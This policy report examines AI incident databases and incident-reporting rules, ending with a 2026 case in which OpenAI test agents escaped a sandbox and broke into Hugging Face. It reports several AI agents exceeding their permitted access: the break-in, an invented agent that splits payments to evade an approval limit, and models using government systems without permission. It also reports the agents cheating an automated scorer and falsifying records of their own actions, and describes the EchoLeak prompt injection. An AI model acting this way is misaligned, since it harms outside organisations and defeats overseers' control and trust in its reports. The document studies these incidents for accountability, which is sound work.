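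Incident counts from the AI Incident Database and the OECD are both rising steeply, but each has its own bias. Stanford HAI prefers the AI Incident Database for its stable, human-checked records, but notes that they lean towards English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD covers more languages and far more events but does not independently check the news stories. It also changed its method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older events to match, so comparisons across that date need care.

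Both databases also depend on what journalists choose to cover. An OECD paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts the monitor's data into 14 themes and therefore treats each theme's share as a share of media coverage. A theme's share can also fall without any improvement in safety. For example, if health incidents stayed at 30 a month while the total rose from 300 to 435, their share would fall from 10% to 7%.

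### What a count is made of

The number of incidents in a database is the product of four things:

*recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × chance that the harm comes to public notice × chance that a database records it*

Most people who cite a rising incident count want to know about harm per use. The count rose by 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. If AI use doubled over that period and incidents were just as likely to be noticed and recorded, harm per use fell by about 22% (1.55 / 2 ≈ 0.78). These assumptions are invented, and others would give very different answers from the same two counts.

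| Change in use | Change in notice and recording combined | Implied change in harm per use |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | None | Down 22% |
| Doubled | Up by half | Down 48% |
| Doubled | Down by a quarter | Up 4% |
| Up 30% | None | Up 20% |

Nobody has good public figures for any of the factors on the right-hand side. There is no agreed unit of use, because a one-line question to a chatbot and a day's work by an AI agent could each count as one use. The average harm per use also depends on the mix of tasks. If people moved from drafting emails to letting agents make payments, the average could rise even if every task became safer.

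People probably notice some types of harm more than others. A robot taxi that hits a pedestrian is hard to miss, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that AI contributed to the decision. Journalists may also write more about AI failures when AI is in the news.

How likely an incident is to be recorded depends on editors' time and rules. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as a "growing rule set", so an event that editors would have rejected in one year might qualify in another. Sidhu and colleagues note that the database also encourages submissions by ranking contributors on a leaderboard. A few keen contributors could therefore raise the count even if incidents had not become more common.

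Even a perfect count of incidents would give a death the same weight as an offensive chatbot reply. Estimating risk would also require knowing how severe each incident was and how many times the systems were used.

### Do the records show that companies fail to monitor?

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) uses the database to study how companies behave. It examines whether incidents showed signs of the monitoring and reporting called for in the EU AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

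The researchers began with the snapshot of 1,365 records and kept incidents from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to governance after release. They removed cases of malicious misuse, misinformation, scams, impersonation and copyright disputes, which left 480 incidents. Software then searched the news reports and database fields for evidence on each rule. Words such as "recall" or "shutdown" counted as evidence that someone had withdrawn a system.

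Of the 480 incidents, 77.1% had no evidence of the monitoring required by Article 72 of the EU AI Act. Evidence of withdrawal was much more common. In 57.5% of cases, someone had recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually after harm had occurred. Only 24 incidents, or 5%, had come to light through the organisation's own monitoring.

The 77.1% figure is weak evidence that monitoring was absent. A journalist covering a wrongful arrest has little reason to mention the supplier's monitoring plan. Suppose 92% of the companies monitored their systems, but the coverage mentioned it in only a quarter of those cases. Evidence of monitoring would then be missing from 77% of incidents, just as it would if only 23% of companies monitored and journalists always mentioned it. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing documentation may reflect a gap in reporting, and their scheme has a separate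 category for insufficient evidence, but they still label the 77.1% non-compliant.

Another problem with the legal comparison is that Article 72 applies only to providers of high-risk systems under EU law, but the study applied it to all 480 incidents, regardless of the type of system or where the incident happened. Many of the incidents happened before the Act existed. The duties for Annex III uses begin only in December 2027, so no company could have broken them yet.

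Mumtaz and colleagues put most emphasis on another finding, that 87.5% of the 24 incidents organisations detected themselves counted as compliant or partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the rest. But how an incident was detected was part of the test for compliance, so an organisation that found the problem through its own monitoring had, almost by definition, shown evidence of monitoring. Mumtaz and colleagues also mention that well-run organisations may be more likely to monitor, and that problems they detect and fix quietly may never enter the database.

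The study reports that 99.6% of incidents lacked evidence of a data protection impact assessment. This is weak evidence that the assessments weren't done, because companies seldom publish these internal documents. The paper also lists no coding rule for this requirement.

Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of companies' internal records of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. These incidents may include ordinary technical failures that would never make the news, so they are not directly comparable with those in the public database. But the contrast with the 5% figure suggests that that figure depends heavily on how the public database collects its cases.

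### What companies say about their own monitoring

Company documents are another place to look for monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues read the public safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and noted which practices each described explicitly, excluding vague commitments.

| Practice | Developers describing it explicitly, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Bug bounties | 8 |
| Monitoring of users | 7 |
| Channels for reporting problems | 6 |
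| Monitoring of outputs | 6 |
| Escalation and whistleblowing | 4 |
| Ways to trace outputs or uses downstream | 2 |

About half of the frameworks also set out a dedicated process for responding to incidents. Microsoft's framework covered most of the practices in detail, while Meta's described none of them explicitly.

These figures probably understate what companies do, as Sidhu and colleagues recognise. Anthropic's documents received no mark for monitoring users, although the company has built Clio to analyse their conversations. Google DeepMind's received none for reporting channels, although Google's products have a feedback button and a form. The figures could also overstate what companies do, since a company can describe a monitoring programme that barely functions. The frameworks vary so much in scope and detail that outsiders cannot use them to compare one company's monitoring with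 another's.

Sidhu and colleagues propose monitoring guidelines and a template for incident reports. Under the template's principles, the first report would ask only for what a reporter can reasonably know, and the reporter would mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. A later report could cover the causes. They also found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses involving AI, although other high-risk industries collect near misses as a normal part of detection.

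### Borrowing from disease surveillance

Public health agencies have long worked with incomplete counts. During an epidemic, reported cases depend on how many people take a test as well as how many are ill, yet governments still have to act. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, apply the same reasoning to AI incidents. They try to place each type of harm in one of six phases, and suggest a different policy response for each:

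1. No evidence that it has occurred
2. Rare
3. Expanding rapidly without effective controls
4. Persistently common without effective controls
5. Persistent but reduced by controls
6. Rare because controls work

Their method corrects the counts for reporting delays, divides them by some measure of use and, where possible, adjusts for media attention. They tested it on self-driving cars because California requires companies to report every collision during testing on public roads, along with the miles driven. This gave them a more complete record to compare with the AI Incident Database.

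The two records barely agreed. From 2019 to early 2025, the database recorded between zero and four self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly figures was 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Allowing for late news coverage did not improve the match much. When Abraham and colleagues used each record separately to assign phases, the results matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

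Abraham and colleagues used the miles driven to calculate an incident rate. The monthly number of incidents in the database was roughly flat between December 2020 and November 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to decline. That decline was not statistically significant. If the true rate were constant, a trend at least that strong would occur by chance about 27% of the time. The data therefore do not establish Abraham and colleagues' conclusion that growing use, not worsening safety, explains the number of incidents.

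By reading the individual reports, the researchers could identify when Waymo and Cruise expanded in California and when Cruise left, which helped explain changes in the state's data. They had already analysed the state's figures, so this doesn't show how well a panel of experts would do without those figures.

Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings, were a harder case because nobody counts how many people make them. Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a stand-in for use. After this adjustment, data on 296 incidents suggested a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. The date held up when they varied their assumptions, but GitHub popularity reflects programmers' interest and may be a poor guide to how many fraudsters use the tools.

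The choice of phase also involved judgement. The standard rules placed deepfakes in phase 5, where controls are reducing the harm. Abraham and colleagues chose phase 4 because they knew of no intervention that had reduced the risk overall. Their reasoning is sensible, but a government that tied its policy to the phase would reach different results depending on who applied the rules.

### What a record needs to reveal causes

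Even an accurate count of incidents does little to help engineers prevent the next one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes three kinds of cause that investigators should consider. System factors include the training data and the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Contextual factors include the task, the tools available and any malicious text the agent encounters. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent processed its task, such as overlooking an error message or choosing a bad plan. The term classifies behaviour and doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person.

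To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs three kinds of information:

- **Activity logs** contain the prompts, the web pages or emails the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions and the time of each.
- **System documentation** identifies the exact version and what the developer had recently changed. Serious cases may require access to the system itself, so that investigators can recreate the event.
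- **Tool information** covers what the agent could use, what permissions it had and any errors that occurred.

Public databases lack nearly all of this because they rely on news articles and voluntary submissions. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The public notices described what could happen, but not why the model followed the instructions. It may have treated the hidden text as a request from the user, or it may have identified the text as coming from outside and followed it anyway. These causes could need different fixes, and without the logs, outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft addressed the right one.

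Broad categories can hide differences between incidents even when the facts are public. Ezell and colleagues describe two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and the other after it misread a stop sign. A database could label both as collisions with physical injury and give them the same technical cause, although an engineer would need to fix a different problem in each case.

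The main objection is privacy, since an agent's logs may include someone's emails, purchases and passwords. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted version in the incident report and keeping the full logs for investigators who ask. Deciding how long to keep the logs is difficult. At the time of their paper, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. It had agreements with some business customers to store nothing. Abraham and colleagues found that self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to reach the AI Incident Database. With a similar delay, an agent's logs could be deleted long before anyone outside the company knew there was an incident to investigate.

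An agent's written reasoning also has to be read with caution, because it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision. Ezell and colleagues tested their framework only on public information about EchoLeak, and it isn't yet known whether full logs would let different investigators agree on a cause.

### What have the databases changed?

The AI Incident Database is meant to make AI incidents less likely to recur. Its clearest effects so far are on research and teaching. Russo and colleagues list studies that used it to raise students' awareness of AI harms, to examine regulation, and to assess risks in healthcare, cybersecurity and automated hiring. Researchers can also use incident data to check companies' priorities, as Piao and colleagues did with bug bounty policies.

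The databases can also influence the news. In early 2026, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Abraham and colleagues say the *Guardian* reported four days later that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. They treat the episode as a warning about how much authority people give informal statements based on incident records.

Changes to products are much harder to trace to a database. The AI Incident Database collects companies' responses to incidents. One entry describes how Facebook removed 610 accounts, along with pages and groups, that a media outlet called The BL had used to manipulate people. This was a response to the incident, not an effect of the database, and according to the entry, Facebook gave no details on preventing a recurrence.

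Companies often learn about their own failures more directly than through an incident database. xAI suspended Grok's replies after a public outcry, and OpenAI promised tests for sycophancy after its own faulty update to GPT-4o. A database could still prompt other companies to test for the same fault. None of the uses that Russo and colleagues list involves a developer adding a test or changing a product because of a record, though such cases may exist but be unpublished. Developers could provide the missing evidence with little effort by noting, next to each safety test, which incident prompted it and where they learned of it.

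## Which AI incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast?

Most AI incidents in public databases come from news reports. A law can require the company that holds the logs to report an incident even if no journalist has heard of it. NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define incident reporting as formally notifying a designated authority of an event that meets set criteria. They distinguish this from information sharing, a continuing exchange among companies, researchers, governments and civil society.

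As of early December 2026, developers of the most capable models have AI-specific reporting duties in the EU and California. New York's duty starts in January 2027, and the EU's wider duty for high-risk systems starts in December 2027. The US federal government has demanded reports, but no general federal law requires them. The table compares these rules with the existing rule for companies listed on US stock markets.

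| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority or the EU's AI Office | No routine publication | Set by member states |
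| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
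| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual report by that office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US securities rule (in force) | Listed companies | Cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it matters | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The company's filing | Penalties under securities law |
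| Federal key practices (voluntary) | Mainly organisations that train or evaluate AI agents | Control incident or near miss | None binding | Affected parties and government | Whatever the organisation shares | None |
| White House demand (October 2026) | All AI companies | "Incidents involving their models" | Immediately | Government, affected organisations and the public | The company's disclosure | None stated |

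### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act links incident reporting to monitoring. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Deployers may supply some of the data. For example, the developer of a tool for screening job applicants could ask employers for selection rates and complaints.

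Article 73 applies when the provider learns of a serious incident, whether through this monitoring or in some other way. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
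- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. It may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must also investigate the incident, and before informing the authority it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authority.

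"Fundamental rights" is the hardest item on the list to apply. The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September and took comments until 7 November. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance For Serious AI Incidents* (2025), the draft limits this item to infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from certain regions.

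The benefits assistant described earlier might meet that test because of its errors with second-language claims. One wrongly delayed claim would probably not be reportable, but a pattern affecting hundreds of people might be. The provider could recognise the pattern only if the agency compared second-language claims with others and shared the result with the provider.

Under the draft, companies that already report incidents under other EU laws would need to file an additional report under the AI Act only for violations of fundamental rights, according to A&O Shearman. Operators of essential services such as energy and water must already report disruptions within 24 hours under a separate directive, and financial firms must report major computer failures under another law. A power company would report a blackout under the directive, and would report under the AI Act if its AI system had discriminated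 against low-income areas.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU published in July 2026, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

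Many systems may be exempt for longer. An Annex III system on the market before December 2027 falls under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. The provider of a hiring tool sold in 2026 and left largely unchanged might therefore never have to report a serious incident with it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

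The Omnibus also changed who receives some of the reports. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is now the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. A company that builds a high-risk product on its own model will therefore report to the AI Office, while one that builds a similar product on another company's model will normally report to the national authority where the incident happened.

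### The most capable models in the EU

The separate duty in Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. The duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must track serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them without undue delay. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that fail to do so.

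A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns "undue delay" into numbers. A company that signs the code promises a first report within:

- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

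The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. Article 55 still applies to companies that don't sign, but they have to find another way to show that they comply.

### California's critical safety incidents

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

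1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

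A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

The first three kinds of incident require actual harm. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to report it, although a company that had signed the EU's code would have five days to tell the AI Office. Only the fourth kind covers a warning sign, namely deception aimed at the developer. An agent that tricks a customer or breaks into another company's computers doesn't meet that description unless it also deceives its developer.

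A report to the Office of Emergency Services gives the date of the event, the reason it qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public, such as an employee of another company or a researcher who received no reply from the developer, can report a critical safety incident through the same channel.

The public will learn little from individual reports, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. If the first summary contains few or no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether little went wrong, developers failed to notice problems, or the events fell outside the law's definition.

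SB 53 requires frontier developers of any size to report incidents, but it provides fines only for large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

### New York's 72 hours

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to follow California's law more closely. The amended act adopts much of California's definition of a critical safety incident but shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours.

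In both states, as in the EU, the reporting period starts when the company discovers the incident or has good reason to believe one has happened. Suppose a model deceives its developer's monitors on 1 March, in a way that meets the states' definitions, and the developer finds out on 1 May. A report on 16 May, 76 days after the event, would be on time in California, but the deadline in New York would be 4 May.

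A shorter deadline therefore does little to speed up reports from a company that is slow to look for incidents. Poor monitoring can even give a company more time to report. The EU addresses this for high-risk systems by requiring monitoring as well as reporting. California requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but lets them choose their methods.

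### California's plans to widen the definition

California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws after a series of incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents broke into outside systems. His *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September, gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes. He told the agency to consider redefining critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", among them those that large developers had recently reported.

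The agency's recommendations came out on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they would expand incident reporting, require independent testing and let the state order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. They are proposals to amend state law, so SB 53's narrower definition still applies.

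A broader definition would produce more reports of minor events. If it covered any breach of an agent's instructions, a developer might have to report an agent that opened the wrong folder. But if the definition still required injury, the state would hear nothing about an agent that broke into a company's systems and left without doing damage. Legislators could avoid both problems by specifying which kinds of limit an agent must breach for an incident to be reportable, such as limits on access to outside systems.

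### What US federal law already requires

No general federal law requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes older laws that may apply instead. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads customers about how safe its products are.

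Under these laws, the duty to report depends on an event's consequences rather than on what the AI system did. As Merken and Scarcella point out, a company that discovers alarming behaviour during testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data leaked and no investor or consumer was harmed. In September 2026, members of Congress were considering bills to fill this gap, including one that would require companies to report a model's attempts to evade human oversight.

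Even the general federal rule on cyberattacks is unfinished. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will require companies in sectors such as energy and healthcare to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours once the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues the detailed rule. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported on 10 November that the rule was still awaiting White House review. CISA had meanwhile added fields for describing an attacker's methods to its voluntary form.

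### The ten federal practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls them the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the closed environments in which companies test models.

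The practices centre on control incidents, in which an agent significantly breaches its operator's limits without being directed to by the operator or an attacker. The limits that count are those, explicit or implicit, that define the task or preserve human oversight. Such a breach is a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company.

In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem, whereas a cybersecurity incident is usually understood as one in which a computer system or its data is the target. An incident can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without instructions. But if the agent does so because an attacker hid a command in a web page, NIST, NSA and CISA treat the action as instructed, and the attack is the primary cause.

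The practices also cover near misses if there was a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. For example, an agent might find a working password for an outside system, but a monitor stops it before it can log in. Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a collection of near misses can show which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing, whereas an accident shows only what failed once.

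Organisations should decide in advance how to recognise and grade incidents, and open a channel where affected outsiders can report them. The owner of a website that an agent has flooded with requests may be the first to notice, and needs an address to write to. The three practices in the final stage are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. According to Hoefer, the guidance provides for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies, and calls for logs that nobody can secretly alter and an analysis of root causes.

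Companies have wide discretion over what counts as "significant". NIST, NSA and CISA say that some practices may apply only to more severe incidents, but they list a severity score among the areas for future work. Until they produce one, two companies could disagree in good faith about whether the same event was a control incident. The agencies add that the practices may also apply to deployers.

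NIST also has a broader project under way. Its Internal Report 8621, published on 2 November, summarises participants' views from its May 2026 workshop on AI incidents. The report covers attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, but imposes no reporting requirements. NIST plans to update its general guide to cybersecurity incidents and explore new resources for model developers.

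### The White House demand

A week before the agencies published their practices, the White House took a harder line. Anthropic had told the government that its models had used government systems without authorisation during tests. In response, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the president's AI task force, declared on 9 October that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy the harm. They said the process was "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

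The demand applies to every AI company, but the statement did not define an incident or set a penalty for failing to report one. The task force leaders cited a nonbinding agreement that leading AI companies had signed with President Trump in September. Without a law behind it, the demand would be hard to enforce in court. Companies may still comply, since ignoring it risks their relations with a government that is both a customer and a regulator.

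At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, to design a process for these reports. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, writes that the process should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The meeting also began a 120-day period, ending about 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. The participants did not discuss new laws or rules.

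In November the task force urged agencies to allow at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that suffer AI-driven cyberattacks and voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities in good faith, and called for clearer reporting rules with less duplication, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026). On 3 December, the task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of the September agreement. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) mentions one, hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

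### One incident under every rule

An invented case shows how the rules differ. A wholesaler listed on a US stock market operates in California, New York and the EU. It pays suppliers using an AI agent that runs on a large developer's frontier model. A manager must approve any payment above €1,000. One night, without being told to, the agent splits €36,000 of unapproved invoices into 40 payments of €900 and sends them. The bank notices the pattern in the morning and reverses all 40, so nobody loses money.

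| Rule | Must anyone report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | No | The duty has not begun, and Annex III does not list paying invoices |
| EU, Article 55 | Almost certainly not | Payments reversed within hours are unlikely to count as serious harm to property |
| California, SB 53 | No | Nobody was hurt, and the agent evaded the wholesaler's limit without deceiving the model's developer |
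| New York, RAISE Act | No | The duty has not begun, and the definition is similar to California's |
| US securities rule | Almost certainly not | Investors would hardly care about €36,000 that the company recovered the next day |
| State data breach laws | No | No personal data leaked |
| CIRCIA | No | CISA has not issued the final rule |
| Federal key practices | No, but they recommend it if the event is "significant" | Unauthorised financial transactions are one of the agencies' own examples |
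| White House demand | Apparently yes, with no stated penalty | It covers all incidents involving a company's models |

Regulators might most want to hear that the agent found it could get around an approval limit by splitting payments, since the same method could cost far more at a company whose bank was less alert. But under the binding rules, whether an incident must be reported depends mainly on the harm it caused, and here the bank prevented that harm.

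Small changes to the story would change the answers. If the wholesaler's own software had blocked the payments, the event would probably be a near miss under the federal practices. If a dishonest supplier had hidden the instruction in an invoice, it would be a cyberattack and not primarily a control incident. If the agent had also emailed employees' bank details to a stranger, state data breach laws could require the wholesaler to notify the employees. California's proposed changes might cover the original event, but only if legislators define loss of control to include breaking limits set by a customer, not only those set by the developer.

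The White House demand, the one rule that seems to require a report, also applies to the company least likely to know about the incident. It is addressed to AI companies, but the wholesaler and its bank saw the payments. The model's developer may have processed the agent's requests without noticing anything unusual, since 40 payments of €900 look like ordinary business to someone who doesn't know about the €1,000 limit. None of the binding rules in the table would require the wholesaler to tell the developer.

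## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about the reporting rules?

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed or confirmed that their AI models had got into outside organisations' systems without permission. These cases tested reporting rules that mostly apply only after serious harm.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit software weaknesses, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. The models worked as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and a research model that it never intended to release.

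OpenAI set out the sequence in a technical report in August.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, an OpenAI team notices an agent leaving messages for other agents, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal system, and take it offline |
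| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | A new alert points to unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
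| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. The agents also used four accounts on four other services, and OpenAI began to notify their owners.

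OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it linked its own models to the intrusion, and told the public a day later, but it took much longer to recognise the problem. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. The first warning in the table came 46 days before the attack began. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. On 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

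The public learned of these warnings only in August. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The statement did not mention the earlier warnings.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour. Two work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

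Wijk and colleagues found that the agents went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about the automated scorer, so that they could make cheating look like a legitimate pass. OpenAI had first explained the attack as a search for the test's solutions. An estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's targets cannot be broken in the way the test requires, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Hiding the solutions better would therefore have done little to address the cause.

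The investigation was narrow. Wijk and colleagues, who took no payment, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May. The agreed questions excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a recurrence. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important beyond what they marked.

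The investigators also had more evidence than they could review without AI in the time they had. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

No independent party has published a check of what OpenAI knew before the attack and how it responded. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and verifying it was outside their remit. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that OpenAI "continued business as usual" despite red flags.

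### Why California did not require a report

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The state's attorney general has announced an investigation.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached a similar but more tentative view in July. Of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident, only the one about deception could apply, because the others require actual harm. An event must meet all three of its conditions:

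- **Deception against the developer.** Arnold and Llerena found this unclear, because the agents might simply have used every means available to finish the task.
- **Outside a test designed to provoke it.** This was arguably true, since OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill inside a sandbox and had not planned an attack on a real company.
- **A materially higher risk of catastrophe.** Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet, because the attack caused no physical injury and limited financial harm.

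The METR and Redwood investigators later found evidence relevant to the first condition. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, mostly in small and obvious trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wrote in their reasoning about fooling the automated scorer, not people. Lawyers could dispute whether fooling a developer's software counts as deceiving the developer. Even if it does, the condition on catastrophic risk would still have to be met.

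Arnold and Llerena object that this approach has the order backwards. A report is supposed to give the authorities a reason to investigate, but a company may need a full investigation to find out whether its model was deceptive or whether the risk has risen. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws will have the same problem when they take effect in January 2027.

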